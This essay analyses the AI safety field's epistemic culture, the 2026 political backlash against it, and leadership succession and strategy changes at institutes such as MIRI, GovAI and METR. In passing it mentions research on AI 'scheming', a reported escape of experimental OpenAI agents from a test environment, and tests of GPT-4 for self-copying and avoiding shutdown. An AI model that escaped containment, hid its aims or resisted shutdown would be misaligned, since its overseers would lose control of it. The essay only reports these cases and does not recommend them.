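Readers of a joint statement may reason that so many experts can't all be wrong, but this reasoning is weaker if the experts learned their views from one another.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how this could happen in four places where the field's ideas develop: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It argues that effective altruists and people who study existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. It describes an imagined student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce AI risk, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evening. If that student later signs a statement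 alongside the people who wrote those papers, the student's signature adds little evidence.

A standard formula shows how little. Suppose *n* people each estimate a risk and their errors have a correlation of *r* with one another. Their average is then only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 700 people sign a statement and their opinions have a correlation of 0.2, their signatures are equivalent to about five independent opinions. Adding another 7,000 signatories from the same community would not raise that number above five. The 0.2 is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real correlation, but it shows why a convenor should prefer a few signatories from outside the community to many more from within it.

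Other evidence supports the view that the community is close. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 70% leaned left, about 69% were men, and the average age was 32. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers, funders and company staff who share offices, friendships and sometimes homes, in addition to the shared funders. It also cites a group of researchers who fear that work on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims, could repeat the errors of ape-language researchers 50 years ago, who badly wanted to find language in apes and read too much into what they saw.

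People in the community check claims by messaging trusted colleagues, partly because this is much quicker than publishing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. But the colleagues who check a claim tend to share its author's assumptions.

Ahmed and colleagues do not show that the community is wrong. They chose not to study rival communities in depth, so readers can't tell from their paper whether AI safety is more closed than other fields. The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* whose introduction made a similar complaint about mainstream computer science. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers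 in that field can publish.

The community also disagrees on some questions. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside AI models) "misguided". Two of the statement's best-known signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, built their reputations in mainstream machine learning and became worried about AI risk late, so their agreement counts for more than that of two more forum members.

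*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that the community rely less on trust and reputation and more on things outsiders can check, such as public research materials and written records. A simpler step is for a convenor to ask each participant, before a meeting, to write down an estimate and the main reason for it, and then publish the spread with the final statement. If 40 people turn out to rely on the same two papers, readers should examine those papers and disregard how many people agree.

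### The accusations of autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. A week later, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew 173 million views in under three weeks. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

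The counter-attack started within days. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), an outside adviser to Trump wrote a memo, which circulated in the White House, accusing the movement of building an "AI-doom pipeline" with Amodei at its foundation. Amodei says he is not a member of the movement. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge about the groups issuing warnings. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), Foundation for Freedom Online compares the field to what it calls the censorship industry.

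| Accusation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists organised the employees' letter | Two nonprofits with ties to the movement supported it | That the employees would not otherwise have signed |
| Coxon's resignation was a planned media campaign | He had feared advanced AI before he joined the companies | That others chose the moment or wrote his lines |
| Anthropic stands behind the safety groups | Family ties, past jobs and political donations | That the company decides what the groups publish |
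| The AI industry ran the backlash | Accounts linked to its political groups posted the attacks heavily | That they followed a common plan |

Wang (2026) makes the fullest version of the accusation in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which traces the connections of Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, the backers of the employees' letter. Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked as a director at Longview Philanthropy. Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These links are real, and readers of the letter would want to know about them.

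Wang's claim of a "premeditated effort" needs more evidence than that. The letter's organisers openly credited both nonprofits, which they would be unlikely to do if the campaign were secret. Wang also points out that Guidelight's Steven Adler donated to a political committee that Anthropic indirectly funds, but the donation shows what he supports, not who pays him. Another link is Adler's former employer, the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder is better known for championing technological progress than for warning about AI. Members of Congress made political use of OpenAI's accident within two days, but that didn't require anyone to have planned it.

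The claims about Coxon are more serious and harder to check. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, who say that a public relations firm, DEY., booked his interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any third party. Booking interviews for someone already famous would prove little. But one source made the stronger claim that the firm had booked Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If that is true, some people knew about the announcement beforehand and prepared for it.

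Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, goes further and describes a long-time believer who picked his moment with his network's help. Goertzel, an AI researcher, accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon had no idea what would follow. In Lambert's view, the year's accidents and breakthroughs had primed the public, and similar earlier resignations had gone largely unnoticed. Both writers are guessing at what Coxon was thinking. Lambert better explains the size of the reaction, because a publicist can book appearances but can't make tens of millions of people read a post.

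Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, directed the same accusation at AI safety's critics. He collected more than 10,000 tweets by keyword and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups such as Leading the Future.

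This is good evidence that interested parties promoted the attacks, but weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Johnston looked for accounts that pushed the narrative, so he could not measure what share of all critics had industry ties, and he names several who have none. Big news also gets people talking about the same thing on the same day. Johnston's caution about his opponents' reasoning applies to both sides. A critic's employer is a reason to check the critic's argument, but doesn't refute it. Foundation for Freedom Online, for instance, objects that METR's chief executive has favoured open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR tests AI models well.

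It is unclear whether the attacks worked. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and they think hostility to AI grew during the campaign. They also report fears that the attacks could break up the emerging agreement between the parties. The Pro-Human alliance gives institutes some protection, because a demand that Bannon has endorsed is hard to present as a left-wing plot.

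Openness also protects them. Wang could name the letter's backers because its organisers had already named them, which left him arguing about motives. If the reports about DEY. are accurate, one sentence from Coxon in September acknowledging the firm's help would have left Pirate Wires very little to reveal.

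## Growing, handing over leadership and spinning off teams

An institute that succeeds at research, advocacy or coordination soon gets money to do more of it. The model-testing nonprofit METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*. METR now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team, which is too many people for anyone to manage the way a founder manages a team of five.

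At the start, founders supply a clear aim, donors' trust and speed. A new institute has no track record, so donors judge the founder instead, as they judged Daniel Kokotajlo by his 2021 forecast. The institute can move quickly because one person makes the decisions. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start an evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Californian nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. By March 2023 her team had tested GPT-4 for signs that it could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown.

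The same control becomes a bottleneck as staff numbers grow. Suppose each employee needs two hours of the founder's time a week for decisions that only the founder may make. Five employees take up 10 hours, which leaves most of the week for research and donors, but twenty take up 40. The founder then has to delay decisions, make them without knowing the details, or give up the research that attracted the donors. FHI reached this point when it had around 40 staff but kept the habits of a small group.

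Trust in a founder is also hard to transfer to a successor. Donors who gave because of the founder may stop when the founder leaves, and employees who joined for the same reason may leave too. A founder who sees this risk can use it to justify staying too long.

### Greiner's model of growth

The management scholar Larry Greiner described the general problem in *Evolution and Revolution as Organizations Grow* (1972). In his model, a company that survives a crisis usually grows for four to eight years without serious disruption, until its management style stops working at its new size. It gets through that crisis by adopting a new style, which eventually causes another crisis.

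| Phase | How the organisation grows | Crisis that ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Founders and a few colleagues talk constantly and work long hours | Nobody is managing the place |
| Direction | A capable manager introduces budgets, job titles and procedures | Staff resent having to ask the top for everything |
| Delegation | Heads of units make their own decisions | Leaders lose control of what the units do |
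| Coordination | Head office adds planning and formal reviews | Procedures multiply and slow the work |
| Collaboration | Teams from different units solve problems together | Greiner was unsure, but guessed at exhaustion |

Later research gives some support to part of Greiner's account, the idea that upheaval breaks up periods of calm, at least in one industry. For *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium* (1994), Elaine Romanelli and Michael Tushman traced the histories of 25 American minicomputer makers. Most major changes in strategy and structure came in short bursts, and small changes did not add up to large ones. A new chief executive made such a burst more likely.

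His fixed order of phases has much less support. In *A Terminal Assessment of Stages Theory* (2010), Jonathan Levie and Benyamin Lichtenstein reviewed 104 stage models of business growth published between 1962 and 2006. They found no agreement on how many stages there are or what moves a company from one to the next, and recommended abandoning the approach.

FHI also didn't follow the sequence. Oxford imposed red tape, Greiner's fourth crisis, while FHI's own management was still in the first phase. The table is more useful to a director as a list of problems to watch for than as a timetable. Most AI-risk institutes are too small to go beyond the third row.

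### What a board is for

A charity's board is legally responsible for it. The board should appoint the leader, remove one who is failing, and check the budget against the plan and the reserves. It should also test the strategy, for example by asking the founder what event would convince them that it had failed, and writing down the answer.

Founders usually choose their first board themselves, often in a hurry because they need names for the registration forms, and they ask people who already believe in the project. Such a board may give good advice, but it is badly placed to do its main jobs. Its members joined because of the founder, so they find it hard to imagine anyone else in charge. They get their figures from the founder, sometimes just before the meeting, and they share the assumptions they are supposed to test. The field is also so small that dismissing the founder may mean losing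 a friend, a colleague or a grantee.

Boards of other nonprofits do remove leaders. Marla Cornelius, Rick Moyers and Jeanne Bell surveyed more than 3,000 heads of American nonprofits for *Daring to Lead 2011*, and a third had taken over from a leader who was fired or forced to resign. But most of those boards were not removing a founder.

GovAI's first board after it left Oxford could not have removed anyone. GovAI's review of 2021 listed five advisers: its founder Allan Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner. They knew the subject well and could question the strategy, but Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, one of GovAI's funders, and Ord was a colleague from FHI. Legal responsibility lay with GovAI's new fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Founders who appoint advisers like these should still ask who can dismiss the director.

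Two of those advisers, Toner and McCauley, later showed that a board's legal power may not be enough to replace a founder. They also sat on OpenAI's board, and in November 2023 they and two other members dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. A board that wants to replace a founder needs a successor whom the staff will accept and a reason it can give in public. A think tank's board would also need to know how its largest donors would react.

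A small institute can improve its board at little expense by adding two members who have never worked with the founder or received a grant on the founder's advice. The board can also meet once a year without the founder to write a review of the founder's work. If the minutes show that the board has not changed a budget, a plan or a salary in three years, it is probably not doing much.

### MIRI: a founder who does not manage

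Eliezer Yudkowsky has been MIRI's leading thinker since 2000, but other people have run it for much of that time. Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern earlier in 2011, became executive director late that year. He found that the institute had neglected some simple things. In a 2012 comment on LessWrong, he recalled phoning its advisers, most of whom told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He left in 2015 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose grantmaking project became Open Philanthropy.

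Nate Soares, his successor, had spent about a year as a researcher at MIRI. He had little experience of running an institute. *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* mentions his experience with a robotics team and two volunteer theatres. In March 2016 he made Malo Bourgon chief operating officer and second-in-command. MIRI announced that Bourgon would supervise the operations team, plan events and manage the finances. For seven years, Bourgon did much of the work that an executive director usually does, while Soares held the post.

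In June 2023, after a trial that began in February, Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president. Soares called the change largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", but he also gave reasons for the timing. Morale had been low, he had seen few hopeful paths, and public interest in AI had opened political possibilities that he thought Bourgon could use better than he could. Bourgon agreed about morale, saying it had been hard on MIRI that both its founder and its chief executive were so openly in despair.

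Yudkowsky became chair of the board. MIRI said this reflected the weight his views already had in setting its direction. Because he, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was promising, the board gave each of them a separate budget for technical research, on top of the research MIRI funded as a whole. Others took over the tasks Bourgon was leaving. Alex Vermeer became chief operating officer and Jimmy Rintjema chief financial officer, and MIRI hired a research manager and a communications manager.

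So Yudkowsky can influence MIRI's views without approving its payroll. In 2025 he and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while Bourgon ran the institute. Staff and donors can also see from the job titles who holds power, which is better than having a founder who has officially stepped back but still decides everything.

The board is the weak point of this arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares sat on it when Bourgon took over, but he didn't, so two of his colleagues helped to decide whether he kept his job. The arrangement has lasted more than three years, probably because the three had worked together for so long. A chief executive hired from outside would find it much harder to overrule them. Separate research budgets let three people disagree without conflict, but an institute that gave one to every senior researcher would no longer have a common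 plan.

### What studies of founder succession have found

There are few studies of founder succession in nonprofits, and most are small. *Making Founder Successions Work* (2018), by Jari Tuomala, Donald Yeh and Katie Smith Milway, questioned the usual advice that a founder should leave completely. It drew on a survey and interviews for Bridgespan, a consulting group for nonprofits, and found that an organisation can benefit when the founder stays on in a new role, as long as everyone handles that role properly. MIRI's experience is consistent with this. The evidence is weak, though, because organisations that collapsed after a founder left are less likely to appear in a survey, and the people who arranged a succession have reason to call it a success.

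Better data exist for companies. Noam Wasserman followed 202 internet firms for *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003). Founders became more likely to lose the top job once they had finished developing the product, and again when they raised money from outside investors. Founders who did well reached these points sooner, so they also lost control sooner.

Wasserman's result probably does not apply to think tanks. Investors get shares and often board seats, which let them insist on an experienced manager, but donors get neither. An institute can raise $10 million and triple its staff without anyone asking whether the founder is still the right person to lead it, so the board has to raise the question. Few nonprofits prepare for a change of leader. In the *Daring to Lead* survey, only 17% had a written succession plan.

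Founders of AI-risk institutes also leave for reasons that have little to do with growth. Dafoe went to DeepMind, and the first chief executive of the Center for AI Policy left because he doubted the plan would work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, has changed leaders several times. A succession plan that assumes a founder will retire after a year's notice would not have helped much in such cases.

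Some founders return to lead their organisations after stepping down. In April 2024 Barnes handed over the top post at METR to Emma Abele, who became executive director, and moved to leading its research. Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, introduced Barnes as head of research that July. Abele has been on leave since February 2025 but still advises METR and sits on its board, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. METR's *Beth Barnes* now lists Barnes as chief executive. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, left in 2024 to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute and returned as executive director in August 2026.

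A small institute is safer if its founder can return. But staff who expect a return may treat the successor as a caretaker and save difficult questions for the founder.

### Three teams that left

Growth can also end with part of the institute leaving. The three best-known separations in this field had different causes.

| | GovAI, 2021 | METR, 2023 | Mechanize, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | FHI, at Oxford | ARC | Epoch AI |
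| Reason | Oxford would not let Dafoe also work at DeepMind | ARC had finished incubating the team | Three researchers wanted to build tools for automating work |
| Name | Team kept its own | Team gave up "ARC Evals" | New name |
| Staff | Ben Garfinkel and several colleagues | The evaluation team | Three people |
| Money | $3.8 million in new funds | Its own donations | Investors |
| Parent's loss | Its AI governance group | Its best-known project | A co-founder, and some supporters' trust |

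#### GovAI leaves Oxford

GovAI's move out of the University of Oxford took several months and was its main priority for 2021. Three senior staff led the work, which included finding a sponsor, redrawing the management structure, building a website and raising money. After leaving, GovAI still had a host organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Garfinkel wrote that the change had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and choosing programmes.

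GovAI's leadership passed from Dafoe to Garfinkel in steps. In *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI said Dafoe would stay as a co-leader. By the end of the year he was president, and Garfinkel, who had been with the group for five years, was acting director. GovAI's annual report (GovAI, 2023) lists Garfinkel as director.

Dafoe's double role worried one reader of the announcement, who asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies if a DeepMind employee helped to lead it. GovAI's staff replied that they had not yet decided how to manage such conflicts. They expected people with a clear conflict to withdraw from a decision, such as one about a ranking of AI companies, and they published a policy when GovAI relaunched. Withdrawing works for a single report but less well for choosing what to study, because if a leader avoids a topic, there is no decision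 to withdraw from.

FHI paid most of the cost, since the faculty's hiring freeze stopped it from rebuilding the group.

#### METR leaves ARC

METR's departure was the most orderly of the three. ARC had treated Barnes's evaluation team as a project to incubate. The team tested real models for AI companies, while Christiano's researchers worked on theory. Barnes's team announced its plan to leave in September 2023 and finished the move in December, under a new name. Abele, who had joined Barnes that March, helped set up the new organisation.

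The team lost some recognition by giving up the old name, because its tests of GPT-4 had made "ARC" familiar to journalists, but the change prevented years of confusion between the two organisations. ARC lost its most visible work and went back to its original purpose, theoretical research. Christiano says he returned to this research because he thinks it is promising and too few people value it. A parent organisation benefits from a spin-off when its leader would otherwise have to divide their attention between two unrelated jobs.

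#### Epoch's researchers start a company

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize. Besiroglu had been on the seven-person founding team that Epoch announced at its launch. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces and tests for training AI agents, with the eventual aim of automating all work. On its website, the company cited the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year, to indicate the size of the market. Fortune reported that people on social media mocked the venture and questioned Epoch's integrity.

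Epoch had not planned this departure, though it publicly wished the founders well. Critics in AI safety objected that money given to reduce AI risks had supported people who now wanted to speed up AI. Defenders answered that Epoch had promised data and forecasts, not a position on safety, and that Barnett had been open about his views for years. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said his employees held a range of opinions and that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more.

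The defenders have the better case about the three researchers, who seem to have acted on beliefs they had never hidden, but the critics have a stronger case about the money. In early 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025, and some donors may have assumed that its leaders would still share their worries by then. One critic suggested that an organisation whose outlook has changed might owe its donors an offer to return unspent money. That would be a lot to ask of a group that delivered the research it promised, but the more years a grant covers, the more likely the people spending it are to change their minds before it runs out.

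Some critics also asked whether Mechanize should pay if it used Epoch's benchmarks. An outside valuation, like the one Apollo Research commissioned, can settle that kind of question in advance.

### Matters to settle beforehand

People find these questions easiest to answer before they need the answers, while the founder, the successor and the parent are on good terms. For a change of leader, they should settle:

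- Who decides on research, hiring, the budget and public statements, with one name for each.
- Who can dismiss the new leader, and whether the founder gets a vote.
- How long any trial lasts and who judges it. MIRI's took about four months.
- Whether the founder may come back, and who would decide.
- Who will introduce the successor to each large donor, and whether any donor's support depends on the founder.
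- How the institute will handle conflicts of interest if the founder takes another job. It should publish the rules on the day it announces the job.

A team that is leaving its parent has some further points to agree:

- Who keeps the name, the website, the data and the right to publish unfinished work. METR gave up its old name, yet the team's former web address still leads to its site.
- Which staff may move, and whose permission they need. Several of GovAI's future staff had to wait for Oxford's approval.
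- Which grants move, if the funders agree, and on what terms. GovAI's review of 2021 at first named a donor who wanted to stay anonymous, because the grant letter had left that out.
- Who would repay a grant if someone demanded it back. ARC had said it would return $1.25 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation before METR left, which spared the two groups an argument.
- What the parent will stop doing, and who will answer questions about the old work.
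- What employees may take with them if they start a company, and at what price.

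## Deciding to change course and carrying it out

A change of course replaces an organisation's main strategy, so it is more disruptive than swapping one project for another. Staff may lose the work they came to do, and donors may find their money supporting something they never chose. MIRI has changed course several times since 2000 and has explained most of its reasons, including the embarrassing ones, in writing.

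### MIRI's path from speeding up AI to mathematics

MIRI's founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such an AI friendly, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment.

| Turn | Belief MIRI gave up | Evidence it gave | Delay | What it dropped |
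|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2003 | Smarter AI will be more moral | Yudkowsky's own reasoning | Up to three years | The aim of speeding AI up |
| About 2006 | Probably that a small team could manage alone | None stated | Unknown | Unclear |
| 2013 | More public outreach is worth MIRI's time | Oxford and Cambridge had more prestige; a first mathematics workshop went well | About five months after the workshop | Its annual conference, rationality training and most outreach |
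| 2017 | Its longer timelines for AGI | AlphaGo's success at the game of Go; more money and talent in AI | About a year after AlphaGo's best-known win | Much of a new machine-learning agenda; publishing most results |
| 2020 | Its engineering research could succeed in time | Slow progress | A year after it first admitted disappointment | Its leaders' main research programme |
| 2023 | Technical research offers more hope than government action | Slow research, GPT-4 and a good public response | Over two years after the 2020 verdict | Research as the top priority |

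The first change of course was the largest, since MIRI came to see its original goal as a danger to everyone. It was probably also the easiest to carry out, because the institute had few staff and little to dismantle. MIRI kept the idea that it might build a friendly AI itself, but in 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser rewrote its mission so that it would do this only if necessary.

From about 2006, MIRI tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear thinking. It held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, until 2012, according to the Timelines Wiki. MIRI's later summary of its history gives no reason for starting this phase, so readers can't judge from it whether the reason was good.

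The 2013 change of course is much better documented. MIRI (2013) announced it in April, after dozens of hours of planning and with advice from more than 20 outsiders. The institute moved its rationality training into a separate organisation, passed the Summit to Singularity University and kept only its research.

Within research, MIRI chose mathematics over strategy. It had found that few people could do good strategic work, while any mathematician with the right background could understand a clearly stated problem, whether or not they worried about AI. As evidence, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours. His comment showed that the problems could interest mathematicians, but not that solving them would make AI safer.

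MIRI also tested the plan at low cost. Four people attended the first workshop, in November 2012, and 12 the second. Later workshops would cost about $5,000 each, and MIRI preferred to try several formats before hiring anyone. A little over a year later, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reported that events had made MIRI more confident in the plan. It would keep leaving outreach to FHI, FLI and others, and by then this division of work was clear enough to make the narrower focus less risky.

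### The engineering programme and its failure

In 2017 MIRI's senior staff gave a "moderately higher" probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) pointed to growing investment, the number of leading companies that named AGI as their goal, and AlphaGo, which had beaten top human players without a new conceptual breakthrough.

Unusually, the same document compared MIRI's predictions of its own progress with the results. MIRI had scored five research areas from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress) in both 2015 and 2016. Five of the ten predictions were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. The three that were too high all concerned error tolerance (limiting the harm from flaws in a system) and value specification (telling a system what to aim for). Most of MIRI's new machine learning agenda fell into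 those two areas. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) reported that the institute had cut back that agenda because it seemed less tractable than the others. MIRI did not say that the scores led to the cut, but they were consistent with it.

MIRI then put its main effort into a programme that would be much harder to assess. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI's researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training AI, which gradually adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its answers. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, so it is hard to inspect. MIRI hoped to find a method that produced transparent systems from the start, and to test its ideas by writing software.

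The aim was "deconfusion", or being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares's example was infinity, which puzzled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can learn to reason about. He argued that people cannot safely aim an AI at a goal while they are still confused about what that means.

Soares believed the new work could use many good engineers, whereas the older mathematics had needed a rare kind of researcher. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", but admitted that signs of progress came mostly from abstract arguments, with weak support from working demonstrations. MIRI kept most results private by default, partly because they might help others build AGI sooner. Secrecy also freed researchers from weighing the danger of each new idea, but it left few outsiders who might have noticed that the programme was stuck.

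Slow hiring was an early warning sign. MIRI aimed to add ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, but had added two by late 2018. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reported a total of three as of May 2019 and lowered the most likely final total to between six and eight. Much of the case for the programme was that extra engineers would speed it up, so the shortfall weakened that case, though it did not show that the theory was wrong.

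In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly for the time left. The pandemic may have contributed to the decision. Many researchers had moved into small shared households in the countryside, which MIRI said shortened the time between trying an idea and judging it. MIRI described dropping the 2017 programme as the biggest resulting change.

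Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. The answer matters to anyone who might try again, because a better team could succeed if the first one had made mistakes, but not if the theory was wrong. Since MIRI had kept most of the work private, other researchers had little to examine.

Malo Bourgon, who wrote the update and quoted Soares in it, added that MIRI was no less pessimistic about other people's research after losing confidence in its own programme. This is logically sound, because the failure of one approach does not make another easier. Yet MIRI's leaders had also misjudged their own programme, which was a reason to trust their judgement less.

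### The decision of 2023

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It continued some research on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers and helped set up an office for other AI safety groups. In a post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. But its claim that humanity would not solve alignment was close to what Yudkowsky had already said in earnest.

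MIRI's leaders then lost more hope in technical work, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected, but gained some hope in governments. Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023 and his article in *TIME* in March got a better reception than MIRI's leaders had expected, and MIRI reported that the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. That autumn Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

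In January 2024 Bourgon publicly set out MIRI's new priorities. It would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, they should at least build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. Communications would support the policy work, and research would come third. He thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to.

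There was real evidence that MIRI's message was being better received, but it mostly showed that people were paying attention. A senator who asks a guest about doomsday may still vote against any restriction on AI. MIRI did not need much stronger evidence, since it claimed only that it had become more likely to succeed through politics than through technical research.

MIRI also asked most of its researchers that autumn when they expected AGI to arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most respondents expected it within ten years, but one answer of 52 years raised the mean.

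A median of 9 years does not by itself favour advocacy. In the earlier worked example, where research yielded 2 units after six years and advocacy 1 unit after two, research was worth more whenever the median was above 4 years. With a median of 9 years, advocacy is worth more only if the value of research, *x*, is low enough:

x × 2^(−6/9) < 2^(−2/9), so x < 2^(4/9) ≈ 1.36

A director who accepted that poll would therefore have to cut the assumed value of research by about a third before advocacy looked better. MIRI's loss of faith in its research mattered more to the decision than its timelines did.

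MIRI published an internal dissent alongside the announcement. The dissenter accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research would remain MIRI's greater advantage, and recommended technical work that regulators could use, such as ways to measure whether an AI system meets a safety standard. Over the next one to three years, the dissenter expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers inside AI companies than from seeking substantial regulation.

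The dissent's view on regulation has held up fairly well. Nearly three years later, no major government has agreed to a halt and Congress has not passed a law like the ones MIRI wants, although California and New York have passed weaker ones. The employees' letter of July 2026 also suggests that AI company staff were worth addressing. But we can't know whether MIRI would have achieved more with the research that the dissent recommended. MIRI did later follow part of that recommendation by working on treaties and on monitoring chips.

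Outsiders raised other objections. A supporter asked whether people hired for their technical ability could do policy work. Another reader expected MIRI to fail in politics while discouraging people from technical research, which would leave the world worse off. Such discouragement could do harm, because a famous institute's despair may affect students' choice of career. But if MIRI's leaders had hidden their opinion to keep attracting recruits, those students would have chosen based on false information.

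A third objection was about the purpose of a halt. Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should use the time to make people smarter, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. One reader asked why MIRI did not work on that directly. Another replied that it was decades away, while dangerous AI might be only a few years off. If that is right, a halt would have to come first, although somebody could start preparing the research in the meantime.

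MIRI's legal form also limited its new plan. As a charity, it could do only a little lobbying, so it advised allied groups, including the Center for AI Policy, instead of starting its own lobbying arm. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025. An institute that relies on an ally for the last step of its plan should have a second ally in mind.

### What MIRI has done since

MIRI built two new teams: a communications team and the Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could monitor and stop the development of superintelligence. The institute largely filled its skill gaps by recruiting. Stewart (2025), in *MIRI Newsletter 124*, introduces one new colleague who had been Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council and another who is a data scientist.

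The change took a long time to produce anything the public could see. When MIRI described its progress in December 2024, a reader complained that the post gave barely any details about MIRI's work that year. A member of the communications team agreed and said much of the year had gone into hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing long projects. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, almost five years after Soares had declared the old programme a failure.

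MIRI published a draft treaty with the book, expanded it into a draft international agreement that November, and followed this up in May 2026. According to its list of updates, it has also started a news channel, AI StopWatch, and published memos for policymakers, including one that collects Chinese statements in favour of global rules on AI. The memo on China matters because a halt that China did not join would probably collapse.

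These products proved useful when public attention arrived. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not said what people should do about the risk. MIRI already had a written answer, though it might not be adopted.

Separating what MIRI has caused from what happened around it is harder.

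| Claimed effect | Evidence that does not depend on MIRI's word | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The book reached a large audience | It reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and major newspapers reviewed it | How many readers changed their minds |
| The book influenced members of Congress | Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026 | Whether it changed a bill or a vote |
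| Public bodies want MIRI's advice | A Canadian parliamentary committee heard Bourgon testify | Whether the committee acted on it |
| Officials find the governance team's papers useful | None in public | Who they are and what they did with them |
| News coverage now treats rogue superintelligence as a normal topic | Anyone can look up the coverage | How much of the change is due to MIRI |

MIRI wrote in late 2025 that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It also reported that several members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking, but did not name them.

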